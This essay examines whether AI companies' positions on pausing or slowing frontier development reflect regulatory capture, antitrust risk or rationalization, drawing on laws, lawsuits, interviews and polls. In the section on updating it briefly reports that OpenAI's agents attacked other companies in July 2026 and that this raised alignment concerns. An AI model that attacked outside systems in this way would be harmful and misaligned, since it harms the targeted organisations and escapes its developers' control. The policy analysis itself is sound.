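People have claimed that AI rules favour the largest companies for almost as long as the rules have existed. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes the objections to President Biden's 2023 executive order. It illustrates the critics' view by comparing AI to a newly invented hammer. They would have governments punish people who use the hammer to attack others and let everyone else build things, rather than license every buyer.

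Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, makes a subtler argument about pacing. Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere. But he thinks a slowdown would also ease several business problems that have built up because models are improving so fast. (He calls these problems overhangs too, though they have nothing to do with a jump in capabilities after a pause.)

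One of his examples is the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Thompson used to expect Anthropic and OpenAI to earn large profits by tying their models closely to their own harnesses. He has since wavered, partly because Microsoft now runs models from several companies in one harness and plans to let customers plug in open-weight models. When customers can switch easily, a company has to keep releasing better models to hold on to them. A slower race would presumably relieve some of that pressure.

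Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are using up investors' money.

Both arguments identify a motive for the leading companies to support a slowdown, but neither shows that the slowdown would be bad for safety. A fire code can make money for sprinkler manufacturers and still prevent fires. The motive matters more once officials start writing the detailed rules, because companies that profit from a slowdown will prefer rules that restrict their rivals more than themselves.

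R Street Institute expects competition to push established AI companies to seek favorable rules. It reports that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company under that much pressure might well want the government to hold back its competitors. The established companies have also already paid for lobbyists and contacts, while people who have yet to start a company have nobody to lobby for them.

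AI rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals only if complying cost the smaller ones much more relative to their size. Suppose that complying with a safety law takes 50 people at $500,000 a year each, or $25 million a year. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so compliance would add less than 0.1% to that bill. It would add 25% to a start-up's training budget of $100 million.

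The laws passed so far mostly avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For such a company, $25 million is less than 5% of revenue. Start-ups trying to become frontier developers are still exposed, but their largest obstacle is the price of chips. One economist interviewed for a study of lobbying said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" given billion-dollar training runs.

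Broader rules can favour large companies, at least for a while. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the average site used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market was 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

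The GDPR applied to companies of every size, and websites could reduce their legal risk by dropping little-known suppliers and keeping well-known ones. A safety law limited to the largest AI developers gives customers no similar reason to avoid small developers. A licensing system for all capable models might give them one, which is a good argument for keeping the threshold for regulation high.

Some restrictions could exclude competitors even if they cost little to follow. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, as the only one of the three that had not. Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on such models while supporting restrictions that would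 remove what makes them useful.

Restrictions on releasing model weights could well protect Anthropic's business. They might also prevent a disaster, since no one can recall the weights once they are public. Because a rule can serve both a company and the public, an opponent has to show how it would affect the risk as well as who would profit.

### Weakening the rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. It drew on 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. They included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US. None worked at a company that developed general-purpose AI.

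Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed the expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
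| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Social or technical prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Experts described subtle ways that companies can set the agenda, such as framing regulation as a threat to the race with China or drawing officials into technical arguments that the companies were bound to win. They also thought that voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, shaped what lawmakers later considered reasonable. Wei and colleagues point out that such influence can be beneficial, and they count it as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest.

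Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors, and two of them, including the economist quoted above, doubted that it was happening. The other doubter thought AI companies had no reason to build barriers against competitors because they were not yet making money from their products. That reason has since weakened, because the leading companies now have large businesses to protect. The economist's reason has become stronger as training costs have risen.

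One former congressional staffer gave a plausible account of how a strict-looking rule could be lenient. A large company might ask the government to turn its existing practices into law, which would cost it almost nothing and force competitors to meet the same standard. For someone worried about catastrophe, that would be a small improvement if the competitors were less careful, but the leading company would remain as dangerous as before.

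Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The sample was small and not random, and the US had no general-purpose AI law in force yet, so the study is better evidence of how companies were trying to influence policy than of how much they succeeded.

Events since then support the fear of weak rules fairly well. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if their models caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, got many of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because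 it covered only the largest models.

Most of the leading AI companies opposed SB 1047, which counts against the theory that the bill was meant to protect them. Newsom's veto also counts against it, since he objected that the bill did not cover smaller models.

SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, while several technology trade groups opposed it. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiations that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the rest of the law closer to California's.

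A million-dollar fine is trivial to a company that spends billions on computing, so these laws do little to slow AI development. They may still be useful, because they let the public and other governments see what companies are doing.

Most of the money spent to influence AI rules has come from the side that wants fewer of them. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. But the industry is not united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave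 $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Europe has a similar history, which includes start-ups. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. An exemption for a promising local company can weaken a safety law as much as one for a giant. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* searched 100 articles about the AI Act and three international AI summits and found 249 examples of 27 known patterns of corporate influence. These findings show how varied the methods are, but they are weak evidence of how often the methods worked, because journalists are more likely to write about lobbying when it causes a row.

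This evidence is mainly about modest rules. A pause would threaten far more of the companies' income, so they would probably fight harder to weaken it.

### Governments with purposes of their own

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously distrust governments more than companies. They argue that a catastrophe would fall mostly on people in other countries and future generations, who can't vote in the next election, so politicians gain more from military strength and from protecting organised groups, such as copyright holders and unions, than from preventing one. On this view, campaigners who persuade a government that AI is powerful may get a larger military AI programme and rules that protect those groups.

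For people who fear that AI rules would be captured, the best example is America's National Environmental Policy Act. The law, which took effect in 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It was a victory for environmental campaigners, but its reviews now delay wind farms, solar plants and railways that would help cut carbon emissions. Meanwhile, Congress has made it easier for some oil and gas wells to avoid a full review. Large oil companies can also afford lawyers more easily than clean-energy start-ups can.

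The example shows that a successful movement can lose control of its own law. But a review process that slowed every AI project, even for silly reasons, would give many supporters of a pause what they want. The environmental law harms its own cause because it holds back clean alternatives more than dirty ones. An AI law would fail in the same way only if it burdened safety research or careful companies and exempted the most dangerous work.

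Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated in many countries, while building enough nuclear weapons to destroy cities many times over. AI could follow the same path if a pause exempted the military. The pause might end commercial development, where outsiders can at least test the models, and leave the most advanced work to secret projects run by rivals.

The comparison with nuclear power assumes that a government that controls AI companies will also build military AI. But a government could easily leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on autonomous weapons, or restrict both. Companies now do most of the basic research for commercial reasons, so slowing them down would probably slow military AI too, unless the government replaced their spending. In the nuclear industry, the bomb came before the power stations.

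Governments can also take expert advice on extinction seriously. In 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute, although he was already known for high estimates of the risk. But the next administration renamed the institute and gave more weight to competitiveness. This is more like an ordinary change of government than capture, and a long pause would have to last through several such changes.

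The other fear is that a government would use its enforcement powers against its own citizens. Constantin reports that Hodak warned of "an exhaustive surveillance state", although Hendrycks had proposed stopping only the largest training runs.

Inspectors could enforce that by watching a limited number of very large data centres, at least at first. Enforcement gets harder as methods improve. If the limit begins at what 100,000 chips can do in a few months, and the computing power needed for the same result halves every eight months, then after five years inspectors would have to look for groups of about 550 chips. Hodak's warning therefore applies more to a ten-year pause than to a two-year one.

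### When companies agree among themselves

Companies could avoid both captured regulators and an overbearing state by privately agreeing to slow down, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Agreements between competitors face scrutiny for much the same reason that people worry about capture: companies have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a pause agreed between AI companies might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reason for them. An agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples. A pause looks a lot like one, since the companies would be promising each other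 not to develop or sell new products.

Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results, and an industry may not decide otherwise for itself.

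The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop together carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and tell the others to pause related work if one of them failed. That would be easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Felstead notes that firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

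On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They trace the beginnings of the agreement to the employees' statement in July. They argue that a slower race gives subscribers less for their money.

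The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, makes a capture argument while professing to fear extinction. He warns that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Antitrust plaintiffs will probably need to show more than public approval of the same essay. Amodei had asked for government help because he thought the companies could not safely make such an agreement alone, and OpenAI and Google both released new flagship models in November. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Felstead points out that companies face years of litigation, triple damages and separate suits by state governments, which need not follow federal policy. A company's lawyers may advise against joining a pause that courts would eventually uphold.

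Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. In Washington, the request met with suspicion from several directions:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion.
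- Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.
- The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse, though they also suggested ways to structure safety talks without it.

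Some senators had been more receptive. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in 2026 they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law was enough to distinguish real safety work from collusion, but that companies would benefit from guidance. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. One expert doubted that today's agencies would handle this well. Another thought the developers had already shown that they would not put safety first,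 and preferred regulation to any deal between developers.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. That may be true of shared tests and incident reports, but it helps less with a joint promise to stop training, which most resembles a cartel.

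As Felstead argues, a law would remove most of the collusion problem, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring. Opponents of a pause who reject private agreements as collusion and public rules as capture have ruled out every form of coordinated restraint. Each company could then only stop alone, which fails if less careful rivals carry on.

### Crying capture

Companies can profit from accusations of capture as well as from capture itself. If a rule would cost a company money, the company's most effective way to defeat it may be to tell the public that the rule is a plot by big business. People sometimes call this reverse regulatory capture.

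Accusations of regulatory capture have helped to justify deregulation before. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Laura Adler of the ride-for-hire business in Boston, where taxi companies were accused of having captured their regulators. They also question the sincerity of some accusations in the AI debate, particularly when the accuser stands to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has warned of capture while investing in AI companies and promising money to politicians who oppose what it considers misguided regulation.

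Officials also use the capture argument loosely. Trump asked why AI executives would want rules that, if strongly enforced, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while his administration accused the same companies of seeking protection from competitors. Critics need to specify whether they mean a law severe enough to bankrupt the companies or one mild enough to protect them.

Companies that ask for AI rules deserve as much suspicion as companies that oppose them, since almost all of them have money at stake. Their motives alone are therefore weak evidence of capture. The text of a proposal is more useful: which models it covers, who is exempt, how much compliance costs for companies of different sizes, who decides whether a model passes, and who can change the limit. SB 1047 and the final RAISE Act both look more like laws that companies weakened than laws they designed to keep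 competitors out.

### Making capture harder

Wei and colleagues most emphasize expertise outside the companies. If governments, universities and advocacy groups had enough money, computing power and technical staff, officials would depend less on the industry to tell them what is possible. They also suggest stricter limits on officials who leave to work for the companies they regulated, independent reviews of new rules, and public access before anyone drafts a law, while the most important choices are still open.

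Most of the experts doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough to curb it, and many thought little could be done about officials who simply admire technology executives. Wider consultation also takes time, which matters if AI is advancing as fast as supporters of a pause believe.

The R Street Institute prefers private governance to public rules. It hopes that insurers and competing standards bodies would learn which AI systems are safe and lose business if they got it wrong. This could work for faulty products and ordinary accidents, but it suits catastrophic risk badly, because no insurer could pay for a disaster on that scale and the mistake would become clear too late. Private inspectors can also be captured. Wei and colleagues warn that auditors who depend on AI companies for work and attend the same events may become reluctant to fail them. Amodei's outside evaluators would therefore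 need independent funding and a duty to publish what they find.

A pause that simply limits training runs would be most vulnerable to capture through the power to adjust the limit as methods improve. Legislators could write a schedule of reductions into the law, so that companies would have to win a public vote to stop the limit from falling, instead of quietly persuading an official to leave it alone. They could also apply the limit to military and intelligence projects and let inspectors with security clearance check them, so that the government would not be asking companies to stop while it kept going.

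## Whether the premises are reasons or rationalizations

In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant warned that society might get only one chance to pause AI and should save it for later. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, replied that this "sounds smart" and that people repeat it because it lets them go on as before. She thought most people who make the argument were apologists for the AI industry, and she was just as dismissive of the hardware overhang argument.

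Elmore accuses these people of rationalizing, which means giving a reason for a conclusion they hold on other grounds and would keep if the reason failed. For example, an engineer might stay at an AI company because the work is fascinating and well paid, while sincerely believing they stay because a pause would cause an overhang. Refuting the overhang argument would not persuade the engineer to leave.

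People in AI safety disagree about who has made the bigger mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what their movement had got wrong. Common answers included supporting the leading AI companies, which encouraged a race, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

### How people reason towards a conclusion they want

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to reach. She argued that to believe what they want, people need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search for supporting facts. This feels like honest thinking to the person doing it, so accusing someone of rationalizing is different from accusing them of lying.

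Motivation also affects how much evidence people demand. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The experimenters told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Similarly, someone who enjoys building AI might accept the overhang argument on first hearing but want every detail of an inspection system before taking a treaty seriously.

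Looking more sceptically at evidence against a view can be rational if someone has good grounds for holding it. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that experiments on political reasoning often fail to separate people's motives from their earlier beliefs.

A suspect motive doesn't make an argument false either. If chips get 49% better value each year, that is true no matter who says it. Motive matters when someone asks people to take their word for something. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a pause would be dangerous, and an AI executive says it would be. If the executive would be 95% likely to say so if it were true and 80% likely if it were false, you should raise your estimate only to about 54%. If an independent expert would be 95% likely to say so if it were true but only 20% likely if it were false, hearing it from the expert instead should raise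 your estimate to about 83%.

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but four tests of what people say and do provide some evidence:

- **Repair:** Does the person support a pause that removes the defect they complain about?
- **Conduct:** Do they act on the premise elsewhere, especially when it costs them something?
- **Updating:** Does their position move when the premise gets weaker?
- **Convergence:** Do many unrelated considerations all happen to favour what they were already doing?

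### Repair

Someone whose real objection is overhang should prefer a pause that also restricts chips and research over one that only stops large training runs. If they find a new objection each time somebody resolves the last one, the objections were probably not the cause of their opposition.

Karnofsky does well on this test. He described a wider stop that he would support if others shared his views, and he even favoured an American law under which overhang and displacement could still occur.

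Carl Shulman's premises also look more like reasons than rationalizations. He did not sign the 2023 letter, because he thought a pause would achieve much more later and a voluntary one might waste the opportunity. But he said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. He also welcomed the American rule requiring companies to report their large training runs, since it would help governments act later. He co-wrote the 2010 paper on overhang 13 years before the pause debate, so he can hardly have invented the worry to avoid a pause.

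Belrose raised the objection about tyranny in the same essay as the argument about sudden jumps, rather than after someone had answered that argument. This makes the objection look less like a rationalization, even though Belrose opposed a worldwide pause that solved the problem of rivals. Belrose also rated the risk low, so opposing a pause needs less explaining.

The test is less informative about Amodei, because he rejects a stop partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. No change to the design of a pause could address that reason.

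People can also pass this test easily by supporting a treaty they are sure will never exist, so what they do is usually better evidence than what they say they support. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI foresaw an agreement to limit the growth of computing power, yet its president later helped launch a political fund for candidates who favour light regulation.

### Conduct

In February 2023 OpenAI cited the risk of a compute overhang as one reason to prefer building AGI soon. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Critics asked why a company worried about an overhang would try to increase the supply of chips.

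The best defence is that overhang means unused capacity. A company that trains larger models as soon as new chips arrive never builds up an overhang, so wanting more chips is consistent with opposing a pause that would leave them idle.

This is a good answer to the overhang that a pause creates, but OpenAI's worry in 2023 was about all the chips in existence when AGI arrived. Whether producing more chips helps depends on what is delaying AGI. The table compares a world in which the stock of AI chips doubles every year with one in which it grows 2.6-fold a year, about the recent rate for computing capacity.

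| | Chips double each year | Chips grow 2.6-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI needs 100 times today's chips** | | |
| Years until AGI | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Chips when it arrives | 100× today's | 100× today's |
| Growth in the following year | 2× | 2.6× |
| **AGI needs five more years of research** | | |
| Years until AGI | 5 | 5 |
| Chips when it arrives | 32× today's | 119× today's |

If chips are the obstacle to AGI, building them faster brings AGI forward by almost two years, but the stock of chips is the same size when AGI arrives and grows faster afterwards. If research is the obstacle, AGI arrives at the same time, with nearly four times as many chips available. The extra production doesn't slow the takeoff in either case. OpenAI said it wanted short timelines and a slow takeoff, but its chip building could help only with short timelines.

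OpenAI could reply that someone else would have bought the chips. That may be true when factories are selling everything they can make, but it is a weak defence of a plan to build more factories. The company may also have stopped believing in the overhang argument after 2023. If so, it kept building without one of its stated reasons. It had given other reasons, including the benefits of AI, so this doesn't show that everything it said was a rationalization, but it does suggest that overhang had little influence on its decisions.

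The displacement premise is harder to test in this way. Anthropic supports export controls and wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, as one would expect if it feared a Chinese lead. But both policies also hurt its competitors. Security against theft is a better test because it is expensive and can slow a company's own researchers. Parrack thinks American companies are not on track to secure their models against a hostile state, which is odd if their leaders believe a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The reason may be partly technical, since RAND says nobody can yet provide the strongest protection.

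Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices for the right reasons and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's latest voluntary steps have little effect on AI progress. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly understates the delay, and he regards Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as more useful.

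### Updating

Amodei's views on regulation have changed a good deal. In 2025 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks were now clearly present and that governments should test frontier models much as they test aircraft. In September he asked the industry to slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons for the September change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. He says the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to make much use of extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

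As Amodei came to value extra time more, his position moved in the direction one would expect, which is how people behave when a reason matters to them. Others with different interests made a similar change. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter called Nick, who used to think that slowing AI was like slightly delaying a roller coaster. Nick changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. Mowshowitz had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but after the July attack he thought OpenAI might need to halt until it had solved its alignment problems.

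There are still reasons to doubt Amodei. His explanation of why slowing down made little sense in 2023 comes from an essay he wrote three years later. The evidence that he meant it would be stronger if he had said in 2023 what would change his mind and then kept to it. He also moved only as far as supporting a slowdown that, in his words, would not require "sacrificing commercial advantage".

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposes would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially, and his other measures might add to the delay. But if he thinks a year or two is so valuable, he should want much stronger limits than the ones he has described in detail.

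Commercial interest could explain the same change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning, just as it prepares to go public. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a slowdown could have left it there. By September 2026 it was ahead. A leading company can gain if everyone slows equally, while a stop would threaten its growth. If Amodei were following commercial interest, he would therefore have opposed slowing in 2023, supported it in 2026 and still rejected a stop. His stated reasons imply the same positions. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

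Amodei has promised to stop if he ceases to believe that AI can be built safely. That promise might show whether his premises are reasons or rationalizations, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

Other opponents of a pause have made commitments that are easier to check. Karnofsky's view depended partly on political will to slow AI. The employees' statement and a series of opinion polls have since provided some of it, so his view should have shifted at least a little. Patel would pause shortly before an intelligence explosion, so if he now expects one sooner, he should expect to support a pause sooner too. If that moment comes, his sincerity will be easier to judge by whether he supports the pause or finds a new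 reason to wait.

### Convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, warned against what he called suspicious convergence. He imagined someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When the listener replies that they care more about human welfare, the speaker says giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence because the two goals are so different.

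If five independent considerations were each as likely to count for an activity as against it, all five would favour it only one time in 32. Most real considerations are related, so full agreement is more likely than that, but someone who finds that every consideration supports their existing job should check whether they have looked hard enough for reasons against it.

Anthropic's leaders have many reasons to stay at the front, and all of them also favour building a very valuable company. According to Amodei, a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He also says that carefully built AI is one of the best defences against AI built carelessly. The company's work also helps keep authoritarian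 states from taking the lead.

The innocent explanation is that people choose work that fits their beliefs. Amodei says he helped to found Anthropic because he already thought a careful developer could influence the rest of the industry. If so, his beliefs match his work because they led him to it. He also admits that being ahead has a drawback, which is that it speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that Anthropic could influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies that a company that can do this from second place has less need to race for first.

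Elmore's complaint also applies to researchers who enjoy technical work and conclude that a pause is politically impossible, would come too early and would make AI more dangerous. They may be right about all three. But some popular objections are hard to reconcile, such as the fear that a pause would cause a lasting AI winter and the fear that it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Someone who fully accepts both has probably collected arguments against a pause without checking whether they can all be true.

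### The same tests for supporters of a pause

Supporters of a pause have careers, reputations and donors too. They may also dismiss the overhang argument because it is inconvenient.

Elmore replied to the overhang argument by accusing the people who raise it, which cannot settle how large a later jump would be. A campaigner who expects a small jump needs to explain why methods would improve more slowly during a pause, or support a pause that also restricts research. In another online discussion, a commenter sympathetic to a pause conceded that advocates without a detailed proposal often prefer not to look at the side effects, but complained that opponents treat overhang as a decisive refutation rather than a reason to check the numbers.

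MIRI does better, because it has tried to fix the defect that opponents complain about by writing a draft treaty that covers research as well as training. Its researchers have also published evidence that makes a simple pause look worse, including the count of innovations that needed few chips and the high estimate of how fast methods improve. These findings were partly convenient for MIRI, since they support its case for banning more kinds of research. MIRI has also changed course at some sacrifice to itself. It began by researching how to build a safe superintelligence, then moved most of its effort to campaigning when its leaders decided that the technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time.

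But MIRI's position has the same gap as Amodei's, because it is hard to say what evidence would persuade MIRI that developers could build superintelligence safely. Carlsmith is clearer, because he says roughly how much another year of delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, so he could use new evidence to decide when to stop waiting. He also argues for restraint while working at a company that restraint would affect.

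Grace expects both good and badly written rules to slow AI usefully. If she is right, almost every regulation favours her side, and that convergence is a problem for her argument. Her explanation is plausible, but she has not tested it on actual laws.

The table gives a judgement on each case. "Passes" means that the person's record fits the reason they give better than it fits a rationalization.

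| Case | Judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on partial pauses | Passes | Supports some pauses despite the defects he fears |
| Shulman on pausing too early | Passes | Held the overhang view long before the debate and is open to a binding treaty |
| Patel on timing | Undecided | Has named a moment to pause that has not clearly arrived |
| Amodei on rejecting a stop | Undecided | His reasons and his company's interests predict the same position |
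| OpenAI on overhang | Fails | Tried to expand the supply of chips |
| MIRI on overhang | Passes | Changed the design of its pause to deal with the problem |
| Elmore on overhang | Fails | Answered the argument by attacking motives |

Both failures concern overhang, from opposite sides. Neither changes the strength of the overhang argument, which depends on the evidence about chips and training methods.

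### Surveys of risk and support for a pause

Surveys could show whether people's views on a pause follow from their estimates of the risk, but only if they asked the same people about both and compared the answers. The main recent surveys do not do this. In February 2026, for example, 59 leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100. The published results compare these estimates with predictions of when AGI will arrive, but not with support for a pause.

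Separate totals for risk ratings and policy views don't show how much the two groups overlap. If 60% of a group rate the risk high and two-thirds support slowing AI, the share of the whole group who rate it high and oppose slowing could be anything from zero to a third.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that roughly two-thirds of about 125 alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Respondents also generally doubted that their field was on track to solve alignment. This fits the idea that worried people want more time, though the respondents were volunteers, most of whom had seen the survey on two online forums. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.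 Both figures combine people who want to slow AI with people who want to stop it, so Amodei and Elmore would be counted together.

The employees' statement of July 2026 allows a rough comparison between companies. Mowshowitz quotes counts, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, or its staff may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed. The percentages also understate agreement with the statement, since some people who agreed will not have signed.

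People could sign without supporting a pause. One OpenAI signatory said he was against stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, wanted the world to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed because he wanted the option to slow down. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

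Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey that compares the AI industry with outsiders more directly, though on a different subject. It found that 25% of researchers in the industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic AI researchers were closer to the public. The gap is small given how much money the companies have at stake, and it might reflect who chooses to work in the industry rather than how working there changes their opinions.

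Among Americans, 64% thought in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Support for a pause depends on what pollsters offer:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Common Dreams reports a September poll by Data for Progress in which 68% of likely voters supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence.
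- Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Many people therefore seem willing to accept either a slowdown or a pause, and may prefer a slowdown when they can choose. These polls do not show that outsiders judge the risk more objectively than company employees do. Both the AP-NORC and CBS polls found widespread concern about jobs. Someone who wants to stop AI because it threatens their job may find the extinction argument as convenient as an AI executive finds the China argument.
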